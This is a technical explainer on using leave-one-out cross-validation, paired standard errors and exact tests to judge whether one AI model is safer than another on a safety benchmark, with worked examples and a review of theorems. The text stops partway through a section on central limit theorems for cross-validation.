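# Can leave-one-out standard errors certify that one AI model is safer than another?

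## Comparing two AI models on the same safety questions

A safety benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring each response, used to measure how often an AI model does something harmful or forbidden. Developers, buyers and regulators compare the scores of different models. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Claude Opus 4.8 on a new test about election integrity. Any such comparison uses a limited number of questions, so part of the gap between two models may be luck. Another set of similar questions might have produced a smaller gap or reversed it.

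Statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare two equations that predict house prices or patient survival. One of their standard tools is leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO), which scores each observation with a model fitted to all the others. Software for the method reports a standard error, an estimate of how much the difference between two models' scores would vary from one sample to the next. Whether that standard error can certify one AI model as safer than another depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what the questions represent.

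### Items, held-out items and the word "safer"

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, each item is one prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and the AI model gives one response. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and specialized advice on health or law. A written standard defines which responses count as violations. A group of language models trained to apply the standard judges the responses, and people check a small percentage of the verdicts.

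An item is held out if it played no part in training the AI model or in tuning the test. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. The private prompts make it harder for developers to fit their systems to the test. An item also stops being held out if evaluators adjust their instructions until the AI model does well on it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final result.

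The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats validity as a property of the interpretation that people attach to a score. On that view, whether a higher score justifies calling a model "safer" depends on what the claim covers. If it covers only the recorded responses to these particular items, counting is enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test. Extending the claim to other questions of the same kind requires statistical inference.

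In its *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. NIST found that some pairs of AI models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on that universe. A claim about safety in ordinary use is broader still, because it also covers requests that may look nothing like the benchmark questions. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their results to specific hazard categories and use cases, and add that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

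### From the log score to the elpd difference

Statisticians developed LOO for statistical models, meaning regressions and similar equations fitted to data. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Its log score is the logarithm of the probability that it assigned to what in fact happened. A probability of 0.9 for the actual outcome earns a log score of −0.11, a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69, and a probability of 0.1 earns −2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, gives a sense of the scale: with 22 possible outcomes, a model that considers them all equally likely scores about −3.1 per observation, and one that averages −2.3 has learned something. (For continuous quantities the score uses a probability density, which can exceed 1, and so the log score can be positive.)

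The expected log pointwise predictive density, or elpd, is the log score that a model would earn on average on new data, summed over *n* observations. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2016), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define it as

$$\text{elpd}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[\log p(\tilde y_1\mid y)+\dots+\log p(\tilde y_n\mid y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the data used to fit the model, $\tilde y_1$ to $\tilde y_n$ are new observations, $p_t$ is their true distribution and $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}$ is the average over that distribution. Nobody knows $p_t$. LOO gets around this by letting each existing observation stand in once for a new one:

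$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{loo}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i}).$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$, which is left out because a model usually predicts an observation too well if it has learned from it. The elpd difference is the elpd of one model minus that of the other, estimated on the same observations. In one example, Vehtari and colleagues compared two regressions for radon levels in 919 Minnesota houses, with and without a measure of uranium in the county's soil. The estimated elpd was 10.2 higher for the regression with uranium, and the standard error of the difference was 5.1.

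A higher elpd means better prediction, not greater safety. Suppose an AI model responds unsafely to 16 of 400 items, and a simple statistical model of this record has one unknown, the unsafe rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. If the analyst leaves out an unsafe item, 15 of the other 399 are unsafe, and the statistical model gives the left-out result a probability of (15 + 1)/(399 + 2), or 0.040, for a log score of −3.22. A left-out safe result gets a probability of 0.958 and a log score of −0.04. The log scores for all 400 items add up to −68.2. But an AI model that responded *safely* to only 16 items and unsafely to the other 384 would have exactly the same total, because its record is just as predictable.

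To compare safety, the analyst needs a score that measures it. The simplest is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Vehtari and colleagues allow scores other than the log score, and mention classification error as one possibility. The sum over items is then the number of safe responses, and the difference is how many more safe responses one AI model gave than the other. If the models are already trained, nobody refits them when an item is left out, but the formula for the standard error still applies to the item scores.

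### Why the standard error is paired

Let $d_i$ be the score of AI model A on item $i$ minus the score of AI model B on the same item. Vehtari and colleagues set out the paired standard error for the elpd difference, and with $d_i$ in place of the difference in log scores it reads

$$\text{SE}_{\text{sum}}=\sqrt{n\,V(d)},\qquad V(d)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2 ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the differences and $V(d)$ is their sample variance.

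This formula multiplies by the square root of *n*, whereas the standard error most readers have seen divides by it, because elpd is a sum. If the items are independent, a sum of *n* differences has a variance of about $n\,V(d)$, so its standard error grows with the square root of *n*. Dividing the sum and its standard error by *n* gives the mean difference and its standard error, $\sqrt{V(d)/n}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this second form for AI benchmarks. With four times as many items, the standard error of the sum doubles and that of the mean halves. In both forms, the difference is the same number of standard errors from zero.

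The formula is paired because it starts from differences on the same item. An unpaired analysis would calculate a separate variance for each AI model and add the two. That overstates the uncertainty when the scores move together, as the identity

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

makes clear. Some prompts are easy for almost any AI model to refuse and others trip up most of them. As Miller notes, pairing reduces the variance so long as the two AI models agree to some extent about which questions are hard. The saving can be large. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of AI models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula called for 2.15 times as many items, at the median, as the paired one. The catch is that pairing requires results item by item. Two published averages, each with its own standard error, permit only the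 unpaired calculation.

### An example with 400 items

Suppose that A and B respond once to each of 400 held-out items, with the following results.

| | B safe | B unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 370 | 14 | 384 |
| **A unsafe** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| **Total** | 376 | 24 | 400 |

A is unsafe on 16 items, or 4%, and B on 24 items, or 6%, a difference of 2.0 percentage points in A's favour. The item difference $d_i$ is +1 on 14 items, −1 on 6 items and 0 on the remaining 380, with a sample variance of 0.0497. The paired standard error is 4.5 items for the sum and 1.1 percentage points for the mean, so the observed difference is 1.8 standard errors from zero. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference is then only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Pairing cuts the variance almost in half because the correlation between the two sets of scores is about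 0.49.

The usual method, the normal approximation, treats the difference between the two AI models as a draw from a bell curve. It gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.036, meaning that if the models were equally safe, chance alone would put A at least this far ahead about 3.6% of the time. An analyst who set the threshold at 5% in advance would conclude that A is safer.

The scores depend on chance in two ways, through the choice of items and through randomness in an AI model's responses to the same prompt. The paired standard error includes both, but collecting more responses per item reduces only the second. Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong scores and an even spread of difficulty, where collecting two responses per question instead of one reduces the variance of an AI model's average score by a third. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds, because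 the variation between questions remains.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades a system "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and lower grades indicate significantly lower levels of safety. If A were the reference system, B would have exactly 1.5 times as many violations, which is on the boundary of that grade. A test of 400 items is a weak basis for grading B. With 12,000 independent items and the same proportions, the difference between A and B would be almost ten standard errors.

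### The exact test on discordant items

The normal approximation is least reliable when few items separate the AI models. Only 20 of the 400 items are discordant, meaning that one AI model is safe and the other is not. McNemar's test uses only these items, because items on which both are safe or both unsafe carry no information about which AI model is better. If A and B were equally safe, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one, so the exact form of the test uses a binomial distribution for the number that favour A. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of AI models on the same engineering problems.

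The probability of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 0.058, so the exact test narrowly misses the 5% threshold that the normal approximation had met. The two tests differ because the normal approximation uses a smooth curve for a count that takes only whole values. A split of exactly 14 to 6 has a probability of 0.037, and the result depends on how much of that probability the analyst includes. Kotawala lists two common refinements for small numbers of discordant items. The continuity correction, which shifts the normal approximation by half a step, gives 0.059 here. The mid-p method, which counts half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039.

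Falsely declaring A safer is probably a worse mistake than missing a real difference, which favours the exact test when the two methods disagree. The exact test can reasonably be criticised as too cautious, however. With 20 discordant items, it declares A safer at the 5% level only if at least 15 favour A, a result that two equally safe AI models would produce just 2.1% of the time. The test will therefore miss some real differences.

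The disagreement also occurs on large benchmarks. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between two AI models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,042 items of a commonsense reasoning benchmark. The normal approximation gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054.

Grading errors can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose regrading changes the verdict on B's response to one of the 14 items that favour A from unsafe to safe. The split becomes 13 to 6, and the exact p-value rises from 0.058 to 0.084. If the corrected verdict instead removes one of the 6 items that favour B, the p-value falls to 0.032, so correcting one response in 800 can move the result across the threshold.

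### Coverage, independence and certificates

Under the normal approximation, a 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.2 points. The 95% is the intended coverage, meaning how often intervals built this way should contain the true value over repeated samples. Actual coverage can be lower. If it were 85%, the intervals would miss the true value three times as often as they should. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) study the closely related question of calibration in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*. They simulate many data sets from a known process and compare the estimated uncertainty with the actual errors.

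Good coverage depends in part on how the items relate to each other. Items are independent if, given the population they come from, the result on one carries no information about the result on another. They are exchangeable if their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single population are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items can be dependent. For example, if someone writes 200 harmful requests in two wordings each and shuffles the list, the 400 items are exchangeable, but the two wordings of a request will tend to get the same result. Vehtari notes that exchangeability is sufficient for LOO itself. The standard error also requires independence, because it uses the variance of one item to calculate the variance of the sum.

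A certificate is a claim that one AI model is safer by at least a stated margin, for a stated population of uses, with a stated error rate. The margin makes this harder to establish than a difference from zero. Suppose a buyer wants assurance that A's unsafe rate is at least one point lower than B's on requests like the 400 items. The observed difference exceeds that margin by 1.0 point, or 0.9 standard errors, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.18. At an error rate of 5%, the normal approximation supports a margin of at most 0.2 points, and the exact test does not support even a margin of zero.

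## What leave-one-out means when the AI model is already trained

The comparison of A and B on 400 items involved no refitting. Both AI models are frozen, which means their training is over and the benchmark does not change them. LOO is a procedure for refitting, so its meaning here is not obvious. In practice, the term covers three calculations. An evaluator can put the scores of frozen AI models into the LOO formulas. A developer can refit a safety filter on the benchmark many times, leaving out a different item each time. An analyst can compare statistical models fitted to the finished table of results. Each calculation yields an elpd difference with a standard error, but a higher elpd means something different in each.

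### Frozen AI models and the test-set estimate

Each term of the LOO sum, $\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, depends on the other observations through the fit. For a frozen AI model the other items make no difference. Its probability of responding safely to one item is the same whether the benchmark contains 399 other items or none. If $T$ stands for everything the developer trained it on, then $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},T)=p(y_i\mid T)$, and the LOO sum becomes

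$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{test}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid T).$$

This is the ordinary estimate from independent test data. Sivula and colleagues present LOO as a substitute for when statisticians have no such data, which is common. An evaluator with held-out items already has independent test data, so they do not need a substitute.

One known weakness of the LOO standard error disappears when the AI model is already trained. In true cross-validation, each observation helps to fit the statistical model that predicts every other observation, so the terms of the sum depend on one another. Vehtari warns that this tends to make the standard error too small, especially with few observations. With a frozen AI model, the score on an item depends only on that item and on chance in the response. If the items are independent draws from a population, $n\,V(d)$ is an unbiased estimate of the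 variance of the summed difference. The remaining difficulties, such as related items and a small number of discordant ones, affect any benchmark average.

The simplification fails if the benchmark influences the AI models. Some evaluators put a few solved items in the prompt before each question. If they draw these examples from the benchmark, each item again affects the scores on others. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next creates the same dependence. A developer who tests ten versions of an AI model and reports the best has also, in a looser sense, used the items for fitting, and the reported score will tend to be too high.

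### How the logarithm weights the items

Whether a higher elpd means a safer AI model depends on whose probability is scored, and for what outcome. On a multiple-choice safety question, an evaluator can often read the probability the AI model gives each option. If the answer key marks the safe option, the log score rises with the probability of a safe answer. But if the recorded text is something people wrote, such as abusive forum comments, a higher log score means the AI model imitates the abuse better.

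Even with the right probability, the logarithm gives the items very unequal weights. Raising the probability of a safe answer from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents 9 unsafe responses in every 1,000 attempts and adds 0.009 to the log score. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 prevents the same number but adds 2.3, about 250 times as much, although the AI model still fails almost every time.

As a result, the ranking of two AI models can reverse. Suppose that C responds safely with probability 0.98 on each of 400 items, while D does so with probability 0.999 on 398 items and one in a million on the other two. If each model answers every item once, C will give 8 unsafe responses on average and D only 2.4. Yet C's total log score is −8.1 and D's is −28.0, because those two items contribute −27.6 to D's total. It is reasonable to penalise D for having requests that reliably defeat it, since an attacker needs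 to find only one, but the logarithm is a poor way to do so. It scores a safe-answer probability of one in a million much lower than one in a thousand, although the two are practically the same to an attacker.

The problem hardly arises for an AI model that is very likely to be safe on every item. When $p$ is close to 1, $\log p$ is approximately $-(1-p)$, so the summed log score is roughly minus the expected number of unsafe responses.

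For open-ended requests, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of a safe response by repeating the request. If none of ten responses is safe, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Such items may well be common. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) found in *HiBayES* that on most tasks in a benchmark for AI agents, the AI models passed either every attempt or none, though those tasks tested ability, not safety. The evaluator can avoid the infinity by adding one imaginary safe response and one imaginary unsafe response to each item's count, which gives 1/12 and a score of −2.5. Adding half a response of each kind gives 1/22 and −3.1. With many such items, this arbitrary choice could decide which AI model scores higher.

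Vehtari recommends the log score for comparing statistical models because it takes the whole predictive distribution into account, and also recommends using a score specific to the application. For frozen AI models, that score is the number of safe responses.

### A filter refitted without each item

A probe is a small classifier that takes an AI model's internal activations as input and estimates, for example, whether a request is harmful. Developers fit probes and similar filters to labelled items, so leaving one item out does change the fit. With 400 items, a developer fits the probe 400 times, each time to 399 items, and scores it on the remaining one. If the probe is a Bayesian statistical model, software can usually approximate all these fits by reweighting a single one, a technique Vehtari calls Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. For a larger classifier, dividing the items into ten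 parts and leaving out one part at a time may be more practical. Sivula and colleagues found similar problems with the uncertainty estimates from that method.

This is actual cross-validation, and the terms are again dependent because any two of the 400 training sets share 398 items. One wrongly labelled item is used in 399 of the fits. The scores also come from 400 slightly different probes, none of which is the one the developer will finally use, though this difference is usually small and shrinks as the number of items grows.

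The elpd difference between two probes shows which one gives higher probabilities to the correct labels of new items. It compares the detectors, and neither detector changes the AI model. A better detector makes the system safer only if something acts on its output, such as by blocking flagged requests, and then the errors at the blocking threshold matter most. Suppose probe X gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on all 400 items, while probe Y gives it 0.99 on 380 items and 0.3 on the other 20. The totals are −204 for X and −28 for Y, an elpd difference of 176 in Y's favour. But at a blocking threshold of 0.5, X makes no errors and Y makes 20.

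Rewordings of the same request cause a bigger problem here than they do with frozen AI models. If the benchmark contains each harmful request in two wordings, LOO removes one and leaves the other in the training set, so the probe is tested on an item very similar to one it was trained on. This makes the estimate too favourable, as well as the standard error. Vehtari advises that, for grouped data, LOO suits predictions about new members of existing groups, while leaving out a whole group at a time is closer to predicting for new groups. People who try to get round a filter will probably come up with new kinds of request, which is a reason to leave out whole groups.

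### Statistical models of the results table

The third calculation uses the results of the completed tests as its data. There are 800 rows for A and B, each recording the AI model, the item and whether the response was unsafe. An analyst can fit one statistical model with the same unsafe rate for every response, and another with a coefficient for the identity of the AI model, which gives A and B separate rates. The elpd difference between these statistical models measures how much including the AI model's identity improves predictions of whether a new response will be unsafe.

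That elpd difference doesn't show which AI model is safer, because it would be exactly the same if A and B exchanged their records, so that A had 24 unsafe responses and B had 16. Calculating an elpd for each AI model's record separately doesn't help either, because a reliably unsafe AI model is as easy to predict as a reliably safe one, as in the earlier example of 16 and 384 unsafe responses.

The example with unsafe rates of 4% and 6% shows how the comparison works. It ignores the pairing for the moment and treats the 800 responses as independent. If $k$ of $n$ responses are unsafe, the highest log likelihood that a single rate can reach is

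$$\ell(k,n)=k\log\frac{k}{n}+(n-k)\log\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

With 40 unsafe responses in 800, the log likelihood is −158.81 if A and B share one unsafe-response rate and −157.96 if each has its own. The AI-identity coefficient therefore raises the log likelihood by 0.85.

Any added coefficient improves the fit to data already seen, and LOO corrects for this. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, a left-out unsafe response gets a probability of $k/(n+1)$ and a left-out safe one gets $(n-k)/(n+1)$. Both are smaller than the fitted values by a factor of $n/(n+1)$, so

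$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{loo}}=\ell(k,n)-n\log\frac{n+1}{n}\approx \ell(k,n)-1.$$

Each estimated rate thus subtracts about 1 from the LOO score. LOO software reports a closely related figure, the effective number of parameters, which Vehtari defines as the score on data already seen minus the LOO score. Using two rates instead of one subtracts about 1 more but adds 0.85, for an elpd difference of −0.15. The statistical model that ignores which AI model answered therefore scores slightly higher, even though A gave a third fewer unsafe responses than B.

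The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.3 for this difference. Theorems show that this estimate is unreliable when one statistical model is a special case of the other.

Pairing the results by item reverses the sign of the elpd difference. Of the 20 discordant items, 14 favour A. A statistical model that treats the probability of a discordant item favouring A as unknown has an elpd 0.67 higher than one that fixes it at one half. The sign of the LOO difference for the same 400 items therefore depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Both differences are well under 4, the level below which Vehtari treats an elpd difference as small.

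### How large a gap corresponds to an elpd difference of 4

If an estimated coefficient lies $z$ standard errors from zero, adding it to the model raises the log likelihood by about $z^2/2$. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for the extra parameter gives an elpd difference of about $z^2/2-1$.

| Coefficient's distance from zero, in standard errors | Gain in log likelihood | Elpd difference |
|---|---|---|
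| 1.3 (A and B, unpaired) | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 5 | 4 |

A gap of two standard errors, which most researchers would call statistically significant, produces an elpd difference of only about 1. A difference of 4 requires a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. If two AI models were equally safe, a given one would come out that far ahead by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

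The threshold of 4 was meant for judging whether two statistical models predict differently enough to matter. It would be a very strict test of whether two AI models differ in safety. With unsafe rates of exactly 4% and 6%, LOO would start to favour the AI-identity coefficient at about 470 items per AI model, and the elpd difference would reach 4 at about 2,360. An evaluator with 1,000 items who required a difference of 4 would usually conclude that it hardly matters which AI model answers, even though one gives 50% more unsafe responses than the other.

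### Inspecting the coefficient instead

Vehtari says cross-validation "is not answering directly the question" of whether an effect is non-zero. A coefficient can be non-zero and still too small to improve predictions noticeably. He suggests that it often makes more sense to fit the larger statistical model and look at the coefficient's posterior, which is the probability distribution for its value given the data.

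If all rates for A and B are equally plausible beforehand, and we again ignore the pairing, the posterior probability that A's unsafe rate is lower than B's is 90%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The probability that A's rate is lower by at least one point is about 73%. An analysis of the 20 discordant items gives a 96% probability that such items favour A more often than B. The evidence is no stronger than it was under the earlier tests, but these results are much more useful because they answer the question a buyer would ask.

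The posterior also tends to be less variable than the LOO comparison. Vehtari explains that the posterior uses the statistical model's assumptions, whereas LOO uses the observed data as a proxy for future data. The posterior is therefore only as reliable as those assumptions. For example, a 90% probability calculated as if all responses were independent will be wrong if the items come in clusters.

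Coefficients are also hard to interpret when they depend on each other. If A answered mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones, the data could not cleanly separate the effect of the AI model from the effect of difficulty. Giving both AI models the same items avoids this, but evaluations of agents are often less balanced. Luettgau and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini as agents at several levels of reasoning effort, but tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only with no reasoning effort. Any comparison across these four AI models depends in part on how the statistical model handles effort. Here LOO can help show whether a group of related coefficients matters.

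### Published uses on evaluation data

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, developed HiBayES, a framework and software for analysing the test results. It fits hierarchical statistical models, in which items belong to subject areas and each estimate uses some information from related ones. It compares statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which, like the closely related LOO, estimates predictive accuracy on new data.

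In their main example, they analysed 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and used WAIC to rank three statistical models. The best included reasoning effort and allowed each task its own success rate. What they call the null model left out reasoning effort but kept a coefficient for the AI model. The ranking therefore tested whether effort helps to predict success, not whether the AI models differ. Even for effort, the ranking is slightly indirect evidence, because the best statistical model and the null model differ in two respects. The coefficients are more informative, showing that more effort went with more success for o3-mini at every level of difficulty and for o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

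Luettgau and colleagues use posterior intervals to compare AI models, much as Vehtari advises. On a set of data-science coding problems, the 95% interval was 47–53% correct for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that two AI models differ if their intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than checking whether an interval for the difference excludes zero. They also conclude that two AI models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is more questionable. Suppose an evaluator tests B on only 20 items and finds one unsafe response. B's interval then runs from under 1% to about 21% and contains A's, which runs from roughly 2% to 6%. Under this rule the two would count as equivalent even though B could be several times as unsafe, which gives developers an incentive to test less.

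A later paper that uses the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored how items were grouped could make AI models appear to differ when they did not. This comparison also concerns estimates of performance and does not use predictive accuracy to decide which AI model is better.

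*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The researchers then fitted four statistical models to the successes and failures and used LOO to choose one.

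| Statistical model | Elpd | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Participants differ in skill, tasks share information | −309.0 | 94.4 |
| Participants differ in skill, tasks separate | −310.8 | 97.9 |
| No participant skill, tasks share information | −362.7 | 7.2 |
| No participant skill, tasks separate | −364.9 | 10.0 |

Allowing for participants' skill improved the fit to the observed data by about 141 but added about 87 effective parameters, for a net gain of 54 in elpd. Hong and colleagues give a standard error of about 16 for each elpd but none for the differences. Combining the separate standard errors as if they were unpaired would put the gain 2.4 standard errors from zero. The paired figure could be quite different, but calculating it requires the scores for individual observations. The first two statistical models differ by only 1.8 in elpd, so LOO gives little reason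 to choose between them.

All four statistical models include a coefficient for access to AI, so the elpd differences between them don't measure whether AI access made the work easier. The evidence on that comes from the coefficient in the chosen model. For a typical task of this kind, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In this setting more success means more danger, so even if a score measured performance directly, a higher score would be worse for safety.

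Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used LOO in a similar way in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three AI models more than 25,000 times in total on scientific tasks in eight domains, then fitted eight statistical models to the success rates. All eight included estimates of each AI model's knowledge and reasoning ability. They differed in how they handled the task's domain and scope, for instance in whether the effect of ability, or of the software around the AI model, could vary with domain or scope. LOO selected a statistical model in which the effect of ability varied with both.

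Ríos-García and colleagues' main finding is that the choice of AI model matters far more than the surrounding software. This comes from the coefficients of the selected statistical model, but it does not depend much on which one was selected. Across the eight candidate statistical models, the AI model accounted for 31% to 46% of the variance and the surrounding software for less than 4%. The outcome was again success at a task, and the study did not set out to measure safety. An AI model that carries out chemical analysis more reliably may be more useful, but whether it is safer depends on who is asking and for what.

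## Theorems about the standard error of a difference

Since 2004, statisticians have proved several results about how much the dependence between cross-validation scores affects the standard error of a difference. Most concern procedures that refit a statistical model to parts of the data, so they are directly relevant to the probe and to the statistical models in the results table. A and B are frozen, so each result needs a separate check before anyone applies it to them.

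### A covariance that one data set cannot reveal

In *K*-fold cross-validation, an analyst divides $n$ observations into $K$ folds of $m$ observations each and predicts each fold with a statistical model fitted to the other folds. LOO is the version with one observation per fold. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the prediction errors can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every distribution of the data.

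Suppose the observations are independent and the fitting procedure ignores their order. By symmetry, three numbers then describe how the errors vary together: the variance $v$ of one error, the covariance $c_{\text{same}}$ of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance $c_{\text{diff}}$ of two errors in different folds. Bengio and Grandvalet show that the average error $\bar e$ has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{n}\,v+\frac{m-1}{n}\,c_{\text{same}}+\frac{n-m}{n}\,c_{\text{diff}}.$$

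Errors in the same fold are related because they come from the same fitted model. Two errors in different folds are related because their models' training sets overlap and because each observation helps train the model that predicts the other.

An analyst can estimate this variance by multiplying the errors together in pairs and taking a weighted sum of the products. But the expected product of two errors is their covariance plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the unknown mean error. To reproduce the formula above, the products that correspond to $v$, $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{diff}}$ need total weights of $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to 1. The weights must add up to 0 to cancel $\mu^2$, so no estimator can do both. The contradiction remains for LOO, where the middle term drops out. The proof also covers paired differences between two fitting procedures.

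A slightly biased estimate can still be useful, so the size of the bias matters. For LOO, the usual formula underestimates the variance by exactly the covariance $c_{\text{diff}}$ on average. With 400 observations there are 79,800 pairs of errors, so even a correlation of 1/400 makes the true variance about twice the estimate, and the estimated standard error is then about 30% too small. The covariance can also be slightly negative, which makes the estimated standard error too large.

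Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three terms in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, using a least-squares regression with 30 inputs. Without outliers, $c_{\text{diff}}$ contributed a lot in small samples but little in large ones, where the regression barely changed from one training set to another. When they drew 5% of the observations from a much wider distribution, $c_{\text{diff}}$ contributed about as much as $v$ even with 20 observations per coefficient.

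Bengio and Grandvalet accept the ordinary variance estimate for any already trained model tested on separate data, so the theorem does not apply to frozen AI models. The covariances matter again if the claim is about a training method. Suppose a developer trains one AI model by method X and another by method Y, and concludes from 400 items that X produces safer AI models. Another training run of each might have reversed the result, and adding items would not reveal this. In a simulation with ten separate training sets, each with its own test set, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the correlations made the estimated variance much too small even in large samples. A certificate for A therefore covers only A as released, and the developer's next AI model needs its own test.

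### What refitting adds to the variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give an exact formula for the variance that separates the two ways in which an observation influences the result: through its own score when it is left out, and through the models it helps to train. For *K*-fold cross-validation, and under some further conditions on the fitting procedure, the variance is approximately

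$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)\approx\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{test}}+V_{\text{train}}+2C\right).$$

Here $V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance due to an observation's own score, $V_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to its effect on the expected performance of the fitted models, and $C$ is the covariance between these two effects. The usual formula estimates $V_{\text{test}}/n$ and leaves out the rest. Because $C$ can be negative, the omission can make the standard error too large as well as too small.

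The omitted terms vanish in large samples when the analyst scores a statistical model by the same smooth loss that the fitting procedure minimised. At the minimum, small changes in the coefficients barely affect the expected loss, so it hardly matters which observations were in the training set. O'Connell and Speiser give the example of logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. A developer who fits a probe this way and reports its log score can expect roughly the right standard error from a large set of independent items. This assurance does not extend to the number of errors the probe makes at a blocking threshold, because the fitting procedure did not minimise that number.

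For a frozen AI model, $V_{\text{train}}$ and $C$ are exactly zero, so the usual formula leaves nothing out. For a comparison between two refitted statistical models, even in the favourable case, the approximation is useful only if its leading term is much larger than the terms it omits. The leading term can be close to zero when the two models make almost the same predictions.

### Whose error cross-validation estimates

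After comparing several probes, a developer will deploy one of them, fitted to all 400 items, and would like to know that probe's error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in ordinary linear regression, cross-validation instead estimates the average error of regressions fitted to many data sets of the same size.

The theorem assumes normal noise with constant variance and uses squared error as the score. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted regression's actual error. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, the actual error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and the residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting. If chance produces unusually poor coefficients, cross-validation is no more likely than usual to give a large error estimate.

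Bates and colleagues also tested the usual intervals on a harder problem, fitting a penalised logistic regression to 90 simulated observations with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended coverage. A probe can easily be in a similar position, because an AI model may have thousands of internal activations and the developer only a few hundred labelled items. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which runs a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. This brought coverage close to the intended level in many of their examples.

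None of this affects the comparison of A and B, because a frozen AI model has no other training sets to average over.

### Central limit theorems for cross-validation

For independent scores, the central limit theorem justifies the normal approximation in large samples. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (Austern and Zhou, 2020) and *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) prove versions of the theorem for cross-validation. Both results require the fitting procedure to be stable, meaning that replacing one training observation changes the predictions very little.

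Bayle and colleagues express the requirement with two quantities. Let $h$ be the score on a new observation, or the difference between two scores if the aim is a comparison. The loss stability $\gamma$ measures how $h$ changes when a fresh observation replaces one in the training set. It is the average squared change, after subtracting any change in the fitted model's average score. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much $h$ varies from one new observation to another, once it has been averaged over training sets. The theorem holds if

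$$\frac{n\gamma}{\sigma^2}\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

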